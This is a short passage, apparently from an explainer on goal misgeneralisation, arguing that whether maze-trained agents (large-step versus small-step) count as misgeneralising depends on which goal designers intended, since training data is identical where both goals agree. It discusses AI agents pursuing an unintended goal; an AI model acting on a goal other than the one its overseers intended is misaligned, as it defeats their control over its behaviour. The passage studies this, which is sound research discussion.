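If only the agents trained with large steps misgeneralised, the researchers could rescore the same agents as if the designers had wanted the other goal. In mazes where both goals call for the same behaviour, the training data would be identical, but the agents trained with small steps would now be the ones that misgeneralise.
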